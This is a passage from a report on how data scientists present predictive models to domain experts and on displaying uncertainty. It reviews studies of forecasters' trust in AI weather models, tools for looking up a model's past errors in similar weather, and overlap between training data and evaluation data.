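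**Technical language discourages questions.** The same expert thought that users would often be too embarrassed to say they had not understood. The data scientists felt comfortable explaining terms, and one kept definitions in an appendix to her slides, which she opened when somebody asked, so people too embarrassed to ask would not see them. Some misunderstandings may also go unnoticed because experts and data scientists use the same words differently. Experts used "value" to mean what a model is worth to them, while data scientists used it to mean a number.

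**Experts need to hear about a model's weaknesses early and in detail.** All six agreed on this. One discussed a model that predicts water quality, and wanted to know exactly where it might fail before anyone told the public that the water was safe to drink. The data scientists said they often needed an expert's knowledge of the field to understand why a model was failing.

**Misunderstandings about the training data cause problems later.** Both the data scientists and the experts wanted to know about the data, but only the data scientists commonly mentioned how it is processed before training, such as by filling in missing values. The experts are well placed to judge whether such a step is reasonable, but it was unclear whether anyone usually tells them about it.

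**Data scientists and experts disagree about what performance is good enough.** One data scientist described presenting the result of many months' work to experts, who asked whether the error wasn't still too large. An expert was frustrated because his team had given the developers all the variables and data they wanted and could not see why the results fell short.

**Presentations lack examples of the model in use.** The experts wanted to see how a prediction would help them with a real task, and one said that even an invented story would be enough. They also wanted a comparison with their current method, because without one they doubted that the new model was better.

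The remaining problem is that experts like interactive demonstrations, but data scientists fear that these distract the experts. This creates a conflict in the researchers' own advice, discussed later in this section.

### Nine guidelines

From these problems, Suh and colleagues derived nine guidelines for data scientists:

1. Annotate each chart so that it makes a clear point.
2. Compare the model with current practice, a simple baseline and, if possible, a perfect model.
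3. Use a chart to show what an aggregate metric means, preferably together with the individual cases behind it.
4. Point out outliers and offer a known or plausible explanation for them.
5. Describe the training and test data and how they were processed, with examples.
6. State the model's weaknesses and blind spots, especially if it is to replace an existing method.
7. Begin slowly and offer to speed up.
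8. Provide definitions and illustrations that people can read before or after the meeting.
9. Give realistic examples tied to the experts' objectives.

A presenter needs only time to follow most of these. The sixth is harder because the person proposing the model must also present the case against it.

### A trial with two models

About six months later, four of the six experts agreed to a second interview, in which the researchers tried out the guidelines. Each expert heard two presentations, each proposing to replace an existing model with a new one. The existing model was a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the outcomes of the most similar past cases. The new one was a boosted-tree model, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The new model performed better in both scenarios.

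The first presentation, on the fuel consumption of cars, followed common practice. It included a description of the data, ten sample predictions from each model and a table with R², MSE and MAE, but no charts. The second, on house prices in California, added four kinds of information and four annotated charts, each drawn for both models. The experts then rated how strongly they agreed that each addition had helped them interpret the models' performance, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

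| Addition | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of error by subgroup | 7.0 |
| Examples of the new model doing worse | 6.75 |
| Description of the data | 6.5 |
| Scatterplot of predicted against actual values | 6.5 |
| Definitions of the models and metrics | 6.25 |
| Paired histograms of predicted and actual values | 6.0 |
| Invitation to ask questions | 5.5 |
| Bar chart of errors, sorted by size | 2.75 |

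The **heatmap** is a grid of coloured cells. Each column stands for a range of one feature, each row stands for an error metric, and a cell's colour shows how large the error is for the cases in that range. A strip of dots shows the individual cases in each range. For the harbour authority in the previous section, a heatmap with one column for ordinary days and another for stormy ones would make model B's large errors in storms stand out. All four experts gave the chart the top rating, and one said she could easily draw conclusions because the colours "pop out".

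However, a heatmap shows only the feature that the presenter chose. One that divides the errors by month may hide a fault that occurs with easterly winds. A striking colour can also come from just a few cases, so the strip of dots is an important part of the chart.

The **scatterplot** has a point for each case, with the predicted value on the horizontal axis and the actual value on the vertical axis. An ellipse encloses most of the points, and the narrower it is, the more strongly predictions and outcomes are correlated. The researchers used the plot to explain R², and the experts found it useful for comparing the two models' precision and spotting outliers. But bias only moves the ellipse sideways without changing its shape, so to notice bias, readers need a diagonal line marking where predicted and actual values are equal.

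The **paired histograms** show how often the model predicted values in each range and how often such values occurred. The experts considered this chart the easiest to understand, and one said that the overall shape gave an idea of the errors. Differences between the histograms can reveal a fault, such as a model never predicting the highest prices. But similar histograms are not evidence that the model is accurate, because they do not match each prediction with its outcome. If 10 out of 100 days are stormy and a model predicts 10 storms, all on the wrong days, the two histograms will be identical.

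The researchers showed experts examples of the new model doing worse than the old one, including single cases and whole regions of the data. With each example, they explained why they thought the model had failed and what the failure would mean for the task. One expert said the examples helped her decide whether the models really differed in performance. Another wanted to know whether a poor result had a valid reason or ruled the model out.

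The **sorted bar chart** has one bar for each case, with the largest error first and a red line at the mean absolute error. The charts for the two models looked much alike, so the experts could not tell what they were meant to conclude. One expert said the chart might help if the models' errors were distributed very differently. The harbour example is such a case. If every error were equal to the average for its kind of day, model A's chart would be a flat row of bars at 4 knots, while model B's would have ten bars at 20 knots followed by ninety at 2.

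Suh and colleagues conclude that presenters should leave out ambiguous charts, which take effort to read and may mislead. But when two models' bar charts look similar, they show that neither model's errors are more concentrated in a few disastrous cases, which an expert may want to know. Dropping every chart on which the models look alike also makes the difference between them seem larger than it is. It would be better to keep such charts and note that the models hardly differ in these respects.

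### How much the ratings prove

With four participants, the mean moves by 0.25 when one person changes a rating by one point. The heatmap and the examples of failure differ by exactly that much, so the order of the additions near the top of the table means little. Only the bar chart is rated clearly lower than the rest.

The comparison between the two presentations is weaker still. All four experts saw the plain version first, so they had already practiced the task and seen the metrics before the second. The researchers did not vary the order because they had so few participants. They tried to compensate by making the second task more complex, but this adds another difference between the presentations and does not remove the effect of practice. The tasks also did not come from the experts' own work. The guidelines are meant to let experts apply their knowledge of a field, but the trial asked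 people in drug safety and quality assurance about cars and houses.

The most serious limitation is that the ratings, including the high one for the histograms, measure whether experts found something helpful, not whether they judged the model correctly. The new model was better in both scenarios, so an expert could also have chosen it from the table of metrics without understanding any of the charts. A stricter trial would show half the experts the charts and the other half only the table. It would then give them all new cases, ask where each model is likely to go wrong, and compare their answers with the actual errors.

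Studies in this field still commonly use small groups of experts because experts are hard to recruit. Three experts evaluated *XALIGN* (2026), a tool for examining explanations of predictions based on weather data. Before giving their opinions, they completed interpretation tasks, which were a useful check that they could read the display.

The interviews by Suh and colleagues are better evidence than the trial, because their purpose was to discover which problems occur, not how common they are. The company has begun to adopt the guidelines, and the researchers report that its experts now ask more questions and view the collaborations more positively. This is encouraging, but the observation is informal, and three of the six researchers worked for a pharmaceutical company.

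### Who controls the message

The first guideline recommends annotated charts with a clear story, partly because a story "gives the data scientist more control over the message being communicated". Many experts had struggled with unexplained charts and would welcome this help, but they also wanted some control themselves. Five of the six preferred an interactive presentation to a fixed one, and all six wanted to "play with the model". During a demonstration, one had wished she could enter her own values instead of watching the presenter's.

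Her wish is close to one of this report's criteria for independent scrutiny, which is that experts can choose their own questions. With an annotated chart, the presenter chooses the question, and the annotations will probably favour adoption if the presenter wants it. Suh and colleagues say they did their study partly to increase the number of models in use, whereas an expert should be trying to find out whether this particular model deserves to be used.

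One data scientist said that interactive demonstrations distracted experts, who asked whether the colours or labels could change but not about key assumptions, how the data had been collected or how well the model performed. Interaction can also lead people to mistake chance patterns for real ones. The company's first attempt at an interactive tool failed. It introduced new types of chart, new ways of interacting and new data all at once, and was adopted only after the developers had adapted it to what the experts already knew. The researchers therefore advise presenters to introduce interaction only once the audience is comfortable with fixed charts.

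Experts also learn less about a model's errors from entering their own values than from looking at past cases with known outcomes. If an expert makes up a house and the model values it at $400,000, she can judge whether that is plausible, and whether the price rises when she adds a room. She cannot calculate an error, because the house has no actual price. The most useful control therefore lets her choose the cases, subgroup and baseline in the annotated charts. A presenter could explain a heatmap of errors by neighbourhood and then let the experts name the next feature to divide the errors by, which requires no new skill from them.

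Some readers notice when the text on a chart is slanted. In *The Role of Text in Visualizations*, Stokes, Bearfield and Hearst (2024) showed crowdsourced participants, not experts, line and bar charts with annotations ranging from neutral to highly biased. They found a relationship between the bias of the text and how biased participants thought the chart's author was. Noticing slanted wording gives readers some protection against it, but they probably have less protection against a neutral annotation on a carefully selected chart, since they cannot see the charts the presenter left out.

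### Displaying uncertainty

Many models output an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, which a presenter can show as a number, a colour, a band around a line or several alternative forecasts. Few recent studies of such displays involved domain experts.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. In tests, nurses and shift planners often misinterpreted its 95% prediction intervals, and the uncertainty information made them less confident in their decisions.

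Lower confidence can be appropriate, because a planner who sees that a forecast is very uncertain ought to be less sure of her plan. It is a problem when it comes from misreading the interval. The researchers made the intervals by hand to suit the study's tasks, so the study tests how well people read intervals, not how they respond to a real model's uncertainty.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts reviewed a model's classifications of blood cells together with uncertainty scores. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. This figure does not show whether the scores helped, since that would require a comparison with experts who saw no scores. But the study's design points to a limit of any such display, because it included cases where the model was wrong and its uncertainty score was low. When the researchers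 added explanations of the uncertainty, the experts' confidence changed in the expected direction for correct predictions with low uncertainty and for wrong ones with high uncertainty. The researchers report no such change for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where an expert most needs a warning.

A model's stated uncertainty can also be wrong, so a presenter should show how it has compared with outcomes. *Communicating Uncertainty in Machine Learning Explanations* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2023) describes a factory display that lacked this comparison. For one production step, the model predicted a duration of 155 minutes, with a range of about 71 to 200. The researchers obtained the range by running the model repeatedly with random parts of it switched off and taking the middle 95% of the results. The range shows how much the model's predictions vary, but not how often the actual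 duration falls inside it. The researchers list checking this as future work, along with calculating average errors for predictions of low, medium and high uncertainty.

Two experts, the factory's manager and its production manager, tried the display in an hour-long interview. They rated a density plot, a curve that is highest where most of the predictions lie, as the most accessible chart, with a box plot as a useful supplement. They also valued a short text explaining the range, which they thought would prevent misinterpretation. These are two people's opinions, and the researchers did not test whether the text prevented any mistakes.

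*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) compared numbers with colours in an experiment with 104 non-experts, about half of them students. The participants played customer service staff and chose one of eight prepared replies to each of ten emails. An AI system ranked the replies. One group saw a decimal number for each reply, such as 0.57, and the other saw a green, yellow or red traffic light. The groups did not differ significantly in how demanding they found the task.

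The system's first choice was wrong for two of the emails, and the correct reply was in second place. The displays had opposite effects on these two:

| | Scores of the top two replies | Lights | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One email | 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow, red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| The other | 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow, yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

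The researchers suggest that the red light steered people away from a correct reply, while two yellow lights led them to decide for themselves. In the second case, the wrong reply still had a clear lead in the numbers. If the researchers are right, the results depend less on whether people prefer colours to numbers than on where the designer sets the boundary between yellow and red. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two emails that may also have differed in difficulty. The groups also differed on a third email, where the system was right, and the researchers could not explain that difference.

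**Several forecasts or one band.** A band around a line hides how the possible outcomes are distributed within it. In the wind example from the previous section, 20 and 40 knots were equally likely and 30 knots never occurred. A band from 20 to 40 knots would not show this, and many readers would take the middle to be the most likely value. In *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter*, Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in two experiments with members of the US public rather than experts. They analysed data from 440 participants in the first and 796 in the second. Before the experiments, they interviewed three experts who work with several models. Two of these experts thought that people were especially likely to misunderstand forecasts combined into a single summary.

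In the first experiment, people saw climate projections either as separate lines, one for each model, or as a band around a median. They then picked the picture that best matched how the forecasts were distributed. People who saw 22 lines were generally more accurate than those who saw a band, who were more likely to think that the forecasts clustered in the middle when they did not. The difference in accuracy was greatest when the forecasts were spread evenly, with the estimated chance of a correct answer 64 percentage points higher for the lines than for one of the two types of band. The researchers acknowledge that people who saw lines may have had an advantage because the pictures they chose from also consisted of lines. Showing 9 lines instead of 22 made the chart less cluttered but lost some of the gain in accuracy.

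People also tended to treat the outermost part of a drawing as the limit of what could happen. Those who saw a band were more likely to choose the lower of two values as a realistic upper limit. For a harbour master or a forecaster, this could be a serious mistake, because one outcome in twenty will fall outside even a perfectly calibrated 95% band. In the second experiment, drawing the extreme forecasts very faintly also led people to choose lower limits. Only 2% said they could not see the faintest lines, so most people evidently saw them but considered them less plausible. A designer can therefore make an extreme outcome seem less likely while still showing it.

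Zou and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to trained experts, and they did not test whether people made better decisions. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026), which studied displays that combine a statistical range with a rating of the forecasters' confidence, also used non-experts to get a large sample, and it leaves open whether experts would respond differently. The large experiments are therefore mainly evidence about the general public, while the studies with experts have been too small to establish which display works best.

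### Trust in a model seen step by step

A presentation also reveals information in a certain order, and experts may change their minds as they go along. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert observed this process in a pilot study with four professionals from food and agriculture. All four had experience of predictive modelling, so they probably knew more statistics than most domain experts.

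Participants explored a chart of food prices in European countries. At first it showed past prices and a forecast for the next five years. The researchers then added, one at a time, the uncertainty of the forecast, the model's fit to past prices and the uncertainty of that fit. They repeated these four steps with a second country. At each step, participants answered four questions about their trust in the model, which together gave a score from 0 to 24.

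Two participants trusted the model and two did not, although their expertise was similar. With one exception, their trust stayed the same or rose as they saw more about a country, and fell when they saw the second country. Two participants thought the forecast for one country didn't fit the other's past prices, although the two countries had been closely linked.

The researchers identified six influences on trust from the interviews: whether the results matched the participants' expectations, whether they understood the model, whether it stated its uncertainty, who had developed it, where the data came from and how the model had performed in the past. Expectations were the most prominent influence. One participant trusted the first forecast because prices usually rise, and another distrusted it because the rise was too steep. The developer's reputation also mattered, as one participant assumed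 that the researchers were competent, while another would have trusted a forecast from the World Bank more than one from a university.

The model was a simple curve (a third-degree polynomial) that the researchers fitted to past prices and extended five years ahead. They used it only as an illustration and did not tell the participants beforehand what it was. Two participants trusted the model more after seeing its fit to past prices, and one said the good fit made it more robust. But the curve followed those prices closely because the researchers had fitted it to them, and such a curve can still be far off when extended into the future. A forecast record would have shown what the model predicted before the prices were known.

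If people with modelling experience can take a good fit as a sign of good forecasts, other experts probably will too. A chart of past performance should therefore state whether the model was trained on the outcomes shown. A rise in trust is also not evidence of a good presentation, because trust scores do not measure whether the model deserves trust. In the pilot, the two sceptics may have been the better judges.

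### Showing failures without being asked

In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) describe users who, unlike Suh and colleagues' experts, are not eager to explore a model. The visualisation researchers argue that much work on displaying AI models has aimed to increase trust, on the assumption that users are critical and willing to investigate. In their own projects, they have seen clinicians trust a model's predictions unconditionally, including some that the team knew to be wrong. The system, which predicts the results of cancer treatments, had a gallery of the most similar patients. The people who helped build the system liked the gallery, but the wider group of users neither used it nor saw its value.

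According to Marai and colleagues, a person who trusts a model almost blindly has no reason to start exploring it, so a display should show the model's limits without the user having to do anything. In one of their designs, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data supports a recommendation. The design also shows a second prediction, based on similar patients, next to the model's to make the clinician pause and think. Finding the right strength for such a signal was difficult because text warnings resembled ineffective legal disclaimers, while bolder markers obscured the prediction.

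The article also proposes galleries of failures, collections of cases that a model got wrong, which could help users recognise systematic mistakes. It sets out a research agenda and reports no test of this idea. Experts in Suh and colleagues' trial rated examples of failure highly, which gives the idea some support, but they were considering whether to adopt a model and had an hour to do it. A clinician or duty forecaster who must decide about one case has much less time, which is a good reason to show her the failures without her having to ask.

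A developer who selects the cases for a gallery of errors could fill it with failures that have a good excuse, such as a broken sensor. A fixed rule, such as showing the 20 largest errors of the past year, would prevent this. But the worst errors alone don't show how rare they are, so the gallery should also state the total number of predictions and include some cases chosen at random.

Even a gallery of fairly chosen examples may include none that resembles the case an expert is judging. The two factory managers were generally satisfied with the display they tried, but they wanted to be able to compare similar cases.

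## Looking up past errors in similar situations

Weather forecasters routinely compare similar cases. They consult several models each shift and learn within hours or days which one was right, whereas a doctor may wait months for an outcome. Few other experts get so much practice at working out when a model fails, so forecasters' methods are a good guide to what a tool for comparing cases should do.

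### How forecasters learn a model's weaknesses

The workshops that Remes and colleagues describe took place in Tromsø in April 2024, in Bergen in December 2024 and in Oslo in June 2025. Each session lasted about three hours and began with presentations on verification methods and the latest results for the region. The 50 forecasters later wrote weather phenomena, such as fog, on sticky notes and placed the notes on a board. A note's horizontal position showed how well its writer thought the models predicted the phenomenon, and its vertical position showed how confident the writer was in that judgement.

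Forecasters put 81% of the notes on the confident half of the board and 60% on the half for poor forecasts. They were mostly very confident about their negative judgements and less confident about the positive ones. They often put fog and clouds on the poor half. They thought the models predicted widespread, steady rain well but showers less well, and wind better over the open sea than in complex terrain.

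Forecasters chose what to write about, and a missed storm probably comes to mind more easily than a week of accurate forecasts, so the 60% does not mean that the models are wrong more often than right. Only 44% of the notes named a particular model.

Several judgements matched weaknesses documented in verification reports and earlier studies. But forecasters also read such reports and had just seen the latest results, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The board measured perceptions rather than errors, and some session leaders were model developers.

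The forecasters' most important source of knowledge was their own experience on shift, and they also considered conversations with colleagues essential. But a forecaster sees only the weather on her own shifts, may remember the dramatic failures best, and has to build up experience again when a new model arrives. One participant wished for a way to "look up weather situations and how the models have previously performed". Others asked for tools that search by place, weather variable and situation, and for automatic summaries of how their own forecasts had turned out.

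### What US forecasters wanted to know about AI guidance

American forecasters also organise their knowledge by situation. For *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service between October 2021 and May 2022. One said that experienced forecasters build up a mental "catalog or library" of which model does better in which kind of weather. The researchers wanted to find out how forecasters judge a model that is not yet in this catalogue.

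Each forecaster examined one of two AI prototypes. One predicted the probability of severe hail, and the other predicted what type of storm would form. After reading a short introduction, the forecaster rated the prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. The forecaster then read six more pieces of information while thinking aloud, sorted them by whether they raised or lowered the prototype's trustworthiness, and rated it again.

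| Information | Raised it | No effect | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance against observations | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive view of the output (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Use with a weather model not used in training (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

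(The published counts for training add up to 14, not 16.)

All nine forecasters who could explore the output interactively found the prototype more trustworthy afterwards. They could follow the predicted storms hour by hour and check whether their timing and location made meteorological sense. The two forecasters who reported that performance statistics had no effect on their trust said they had too little information to interpret the scores. The one who rated the prototype lower because of its training wanted a larger data set that covered a longer period and included seasonal differences.

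Almost every piece of information raised trust, which makes the results hard to interpret. Some forecasters gave specific reasons, such as that operational forecasters had helped develop the model, but others seemed reassured simply by having the information. The study did not include a deliberately poor model, so it cannot show whether the information helps forecasters tell a good model from a bad one. The last row of the table comes closest to such a test. The developers had trained the storm-type prototype on one weather model's output and then applied it to another's, which is a reason for caution, yet four of the nine forecasters trusted it more after learning this.

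The importance of knowing who developed a model also depends on how researchers ask about it. Learning who the developers were raised trust for 11 of the 16 forecasters, but participants in the 2024 US testbed that McGovern describes ranked this knowledge as the least important factor in their trust of global AI models.

The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9. One forecaster's rating rose from 2 to 8, but this forecaster still wanted personal experience with the prototype before trusting it further. Cains and colleagues conclude that trust develops in phases that can overlap: forecasters are introduced to the model, investigate it outside their shifts, and use it in real weather. In a survey before the interviews, most forecasters considered it essential to examine a model's predictions for past cases while getting to know it. Fewer than half considered this essential on shift, when they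 have little time, so a lookup tool for the duty forecaster has to be quick.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, for a total of 29. None of the forecasters opposed using AI, although the researchers caution that opponents may have declined to take part or kept their opinion to themselves. The interviewers waited until the end to tell twelve of the forecasters that the product they had reviewed used AI. Several had already worked this out from the description of the technique, and none of the twelve said that the use of AI made them think less of the product.

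Several of the 29 interviewees worried that AI models would miss rare events because they have so few examples to learn from, or that people would rely on the models in conditions outside their training data. Many said they needed hands-on experience before they could judge the models. The interviews ended in July 2023, before Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI ensembles predicted record heat and cold better than a physics-based one. AI models have also entered routine use since then. The US weather agency NOAA launched one based on GraphCast in December 2025, according to Shi (2026).

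Several forecasters also believed that an AI model continually learns from its mistakes. Wirz and colleagues point out that developers usually train a model once and may retrain it from time to time. A model that stays the same between updates will probably repeat its errors in similar weather, which makes looking up past errors more useful.

### Searching the record

Meteorologists already have an automated method, the analog ensemble, that finds the past forecasts most like the current one and uses the weather that followed them as a new, corrected forecast. *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) explains that the method assumes similar forecasts have similar errors. A lookup tool can use the same search but show the past errors to the forecaster and leave the correction to her.

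The search starts from a description of the current situation, such as the predicted wind speed and direction, the cloud cover and the season. This description may include only what is known when the forecast is made, because selecting cases by their outcomes would distort the errors. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) adds that the past forecasts should come from the same model and be for the same place and lead time. Otherwise, the search would mix forecasts for tomorrow with less accurate ones for next week.

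The tool then needs a measure of similarity. A common one calculates the distance between the current forecast and a past one as

distance = sum over variables i of (wᵢ/σᵢ) × √[sum over times j of (Fᵢⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)²].

Fᵢⱼ is the value of variable i at time j in the current forecast, and Aᵢⱼ is the corresponding value in the past forecast. The times cover a short window around the hour of interest, so the measure can distinguish a rising wind from a falling one. Dividing by σᵢ, the variable's standard deviation in past forecasts, makes variables with different units comparable. The weight wᵢ is larger for variables that matter more.

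Suppose that a forecaster at a coastal airport describes the situation by the predicted wind speed and the pressure difference across the nearby mountains, at a single hour. The standard deviations are 4 m/s and 5 hPa, and both weights are 1. (The figures are invented.)

| | Wind speed | Pressure difference | Distance from tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 14 m/s | 8 hPa | |
| Past day A | 16 m/s | 6 hPa | 2/4 + 2/5 = 0.9 |
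| Past day B | 14 m/s | −2 hPa | 0/4 + 10/5 = 2.0 |

Day A is more similar, although day B had the same predicted wind speed. If the forecaster left out the pressure difference, the distances would be 0.5 for day A and 0 for day B, and day B would rank as more similar.

The choice of variables and weights therefore determines which cases the forecaster sees. Researchers usually find weights by trying many combinations or a random sample of them, and the 2021 study uses machine learning to obtain a similarity measure. Weights that give the best results on average may be wrong for an unusual day. A forecaster who knows that wind direction is decisive at her airport should be able to give it more weight, but only before she sees the errors. If she keeps changing the weights until a large error appears, she may have found only a chance pattern.

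Next, the tool retrieves either a fixed number of the closest cases or all cases within a set distance. *A Scalable Solution for Running Ensemble Simulations for Photovoltaic Energy* (2022), a study of solar power forecasts, adds each forecast to the searchable archive as soon as its date has passed. A tool that works this way can find last week's forecasts as well as those from earlier years.

### Reading the errors

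Suppose the search returns 12 similar days, on which the model's wind errors averaged −3 m/s, meaning it predicted too little wind, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. The standard error, which measures the average's uncertainty, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, or 2/√12 = 0.6 m/s. With only 12 cases, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.2 standard errors each way. If the days are independent and the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, the interval for the model's average error in such weather runs from about −4.3 to −1.7 m/s. The model very probably underestimates the wind on days like these.

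The error on the next such day is much less certain than the average error, because single days vary far more than an average over many. It has a 95% probability of falling between about −7.6 and +1.6 m/s. If the model predicts 14 m/s, the forecaster has good reason to expect about 17, but anything from about 12 to 22 m/s would be unsurprising. A tool that gave only the mean error and its standard error would make the correction look more precise than it is.

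The days may also not be independent. If the 12 days came from four storms lasting three days each, and the error hardly changed during a storm, the record would contain only about four independent errors. The standard error would be about 2/√4 = 1 m/s, and the confidence interval would run from about −6 to 0 m/s. The forecaster could no longer be confident that the model has a substantial bias in this weather. The tool should therefore show the dates and count separate weather systems as well as days.

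To interpret the result, she can compare it with the model's average error on all days. If that is also −3 m/s, the model generally predicts too little wind, and the similar cases add nothing. She can also check her usual model's errors on the same 12 days to see whether switching models would help. She should be able to open the map for each day too, since a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place can score as a complete failure.

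The expert also needs to know whether the forecast already includes a statistical correction. If the weather service has used an analog ensemble or a similar method to remove the usual error, but the tool shows the errors of the uncorrected model, she will correct for the same error again.

### When the search misleads

A search for the 12 closest cases always returns 12, even if none resembles the present situation. For an unprecedented storm, the tool might list a dozen ordinary gales with small errors. It should therefore show how much each case differs from the present one, and report that there is no close precedent when all of the differences exceed a set limit.

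The forecaster can relax that limit to get more cases, but the added cases will be less similar. Going from 12 cases to 40 would reduce the standard error from 0.6 to 0.3 m/s if the standard deviation stayed the same. The extra precision doesn't help if most of the added days had a different kind of weather, because the average then describes the wrong situation.

The similarity measure may also omit something important. Suppose the duty forecaster in northern Norway looks up 12 clear January nights and finds an average temperature error of +3 °C. On six of the nights fresh snow covered the valley and the model was 6 °C too warm, while on the other six the ground was bare and the model was exactly right. The average describes neither kind of night, but a plot of the individual errors would show two separate groups, which should prompt her to ask how the nights differed. She may well think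 of the snow, though the tool can separate the nights by snow cover only if the record includes it.

A search based only on the model's output can also retrieve the wrong cases when the model has misjudged the situation. If the model predicts cloud tonight, the tool will retrieve past forecasts of cloud. A forecaster who sees the sky clearing in the latest satellite image needs to add that observation to the search, so the archive must contain the observations that were available at the same stage of each past forecast.

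Finally, a new model version has no record of past errors. The previous version's errors are an uncertain guide, because an update can remove some faults and introduce others. A weather service can build a record by running the new version alongside the old one or on past dates.

### Running a new model beside the old one

The Norwegian forecasters wanted at least 6 to 12 months of parallel running because they expected it to reveal strengths, weaknesses and artefacts that summary scores might miss. They also suggested adding the AI forecasts to their existing tools so they could compare the models directly. In a parallel run, the model makes each forecast before anyone knows the outcome, so it cannot have learned from that outcome in training.

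Weather services already work this way. *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*, from the Met Office, describes a "parallel suite" in which the service tests upgrades alongside its existing methods before putting the upgrades into use. Germany's national weather service began running its AI model AICON in September 2025 and put it into full operational use on 2 March 2026. *AICON* (Göcke, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service's forecasting department verified the model as part of the daily routine. The model's skill was competitive with that of the service's physics-based model, particularly for weather near the ground in the short to medium range.

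The six months before AICON's full introduction did not include a German summer, with its thunderstorms. Even a full year provides few examples of any particular situation. If the 12 windy days at the airport came from four years of forecasts, a one-year trial would include about three such days, and the standard error would be 2/√3 = 1.2 m/s, twice as large as before. A type of storm that occurs in one year out of five has a 20% chance of appearing in the trial. Parallel running can show how a model handles common weather, but usually not how it handles the rare events that worried the American forecasters.

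A model may also change during a long trial. If it has a major update in the tenth month, the forecasters will have spent ten months learning about a version that is no longer in use. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* suggests that weather centres may need to verify models continuously in real time instead of verifying them once. The forecast record would then keep growing after the formal trial ended.

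### Re-running a new model on past dates

Developers can create a longer history by giving the new model the weather conditions of past dates and having it forecast what came next. Bröcker and colleagues note that AI models need little time or computing power to run once trained, so developers can produce decades of such forecasts. This gives the lookup tool plenty of cases, but many of those dates may be in the model's training data. The model's errors on these dates will tend to be smaller than on new ones, because it has already learned from the outcomes.

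The overlap between past cases and a model's training data can be very large. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (2026) ran three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FengWu, on 772 winter dates from 1979 to 2025. Of these dates, 648 (84%) were in 2017 or earlier, within the training period of all three models. Another 66 were from 2018–2021, which GraphCast's developers had used for its final tuning. Only 58 (7.5%) were later. The study was not designed to measure general forecast skill, and it warns readers about the overlap. But if a forecaster's 12 similar days were spread over the years in the same way, only about one would fall outside the years used to train or tune GraphCast.

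Testing the model in a different region or against different instruments does not remove the overlap with its training data. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026), which is about forecasts for small farmers, explains that a model trained on global data has already learned from the weather in every region. Rain gauges and a global data set also describe the same weather if they cover the same days. Dates kept out of training can also lose their independence if developers test several versions of a model on them and choose the best one. The paper concludes that only real-time forecasts and the years after training are fully independent.

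The starting conditions can also make a model look more accurate than it will be when forecasters use it. Re-runs often start from a reanalysis, which scientists produce afterwards. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), a reanalysis may contain information that would not have been available when a real forecast was made.

Developers can avoid the overlap by setting some years aside. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a model for forecasts several weeks ahead whose developers kept 2007–2011 out of all stages of training. Withholding more years would have made the test more reliable but left the model less data to learn from. The developers particularly wanted to train on recent years because the climate is changing. Five years is at the low end for testing this kind of forecast, and researchers typically use about twenty, so the developers also entered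 the model in a real-time competition for six months.

If no years were held out of training, analysts can test the model on years before the training data begins. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) tested forecasts of the start of the Indian monsoon, which happens once a year. Most AI models had trained on data from 1979 onwards, so the researchers added 1965–1978 to 2019–2024, which gave them 20 years instead of six. But the starting conditions for the earlier years are less accurate because they predate modern satellite observations. A large error in 1970 may therefore be due more to the observations than to the model.

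A lookup tool should label each case as a real-time forecast, a re-run on a date outside the training data or a re-run on a date within it, and calculate the errors for each group separately. This requires developers to disclose the dates they used for training, tuning and choosing between versions. They also have to update this list when they retrain the model, because retraining can turn an independent date into a training date. *Suitable Measures* recommends flagging when a model's training period starts to overlap with its evaluation period.

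Cases from the training period can still serve as a warning. If the model was 6 °C too warm on a cold night in its training data, it will probably have trouble with similar nights in future. A small error on such a night is much less informative, because the model may do worse on nights outside its training data. Forecasters can use the parallel run to check how far to trust the re-runs. If the average error on clear, cold nights is +1 °C in the re-runs but +4 °C in a winter of real-time forecasts, the forecaster should give more weight to the real-time figure, even if it comes from far fewer nights.

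## Explaining a single large error

A search of past cases can show an expert how a model usually errs in a given situation. When one forecast is badly wrong, she will also want to know why. Analysts at Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer, wanted to explain such errors in monthly sales forecasts. Their company used simple models and was interested in more complex ones, but complex models are harder to interpret, which is a particular problem when a forecast is far from the actual sales.

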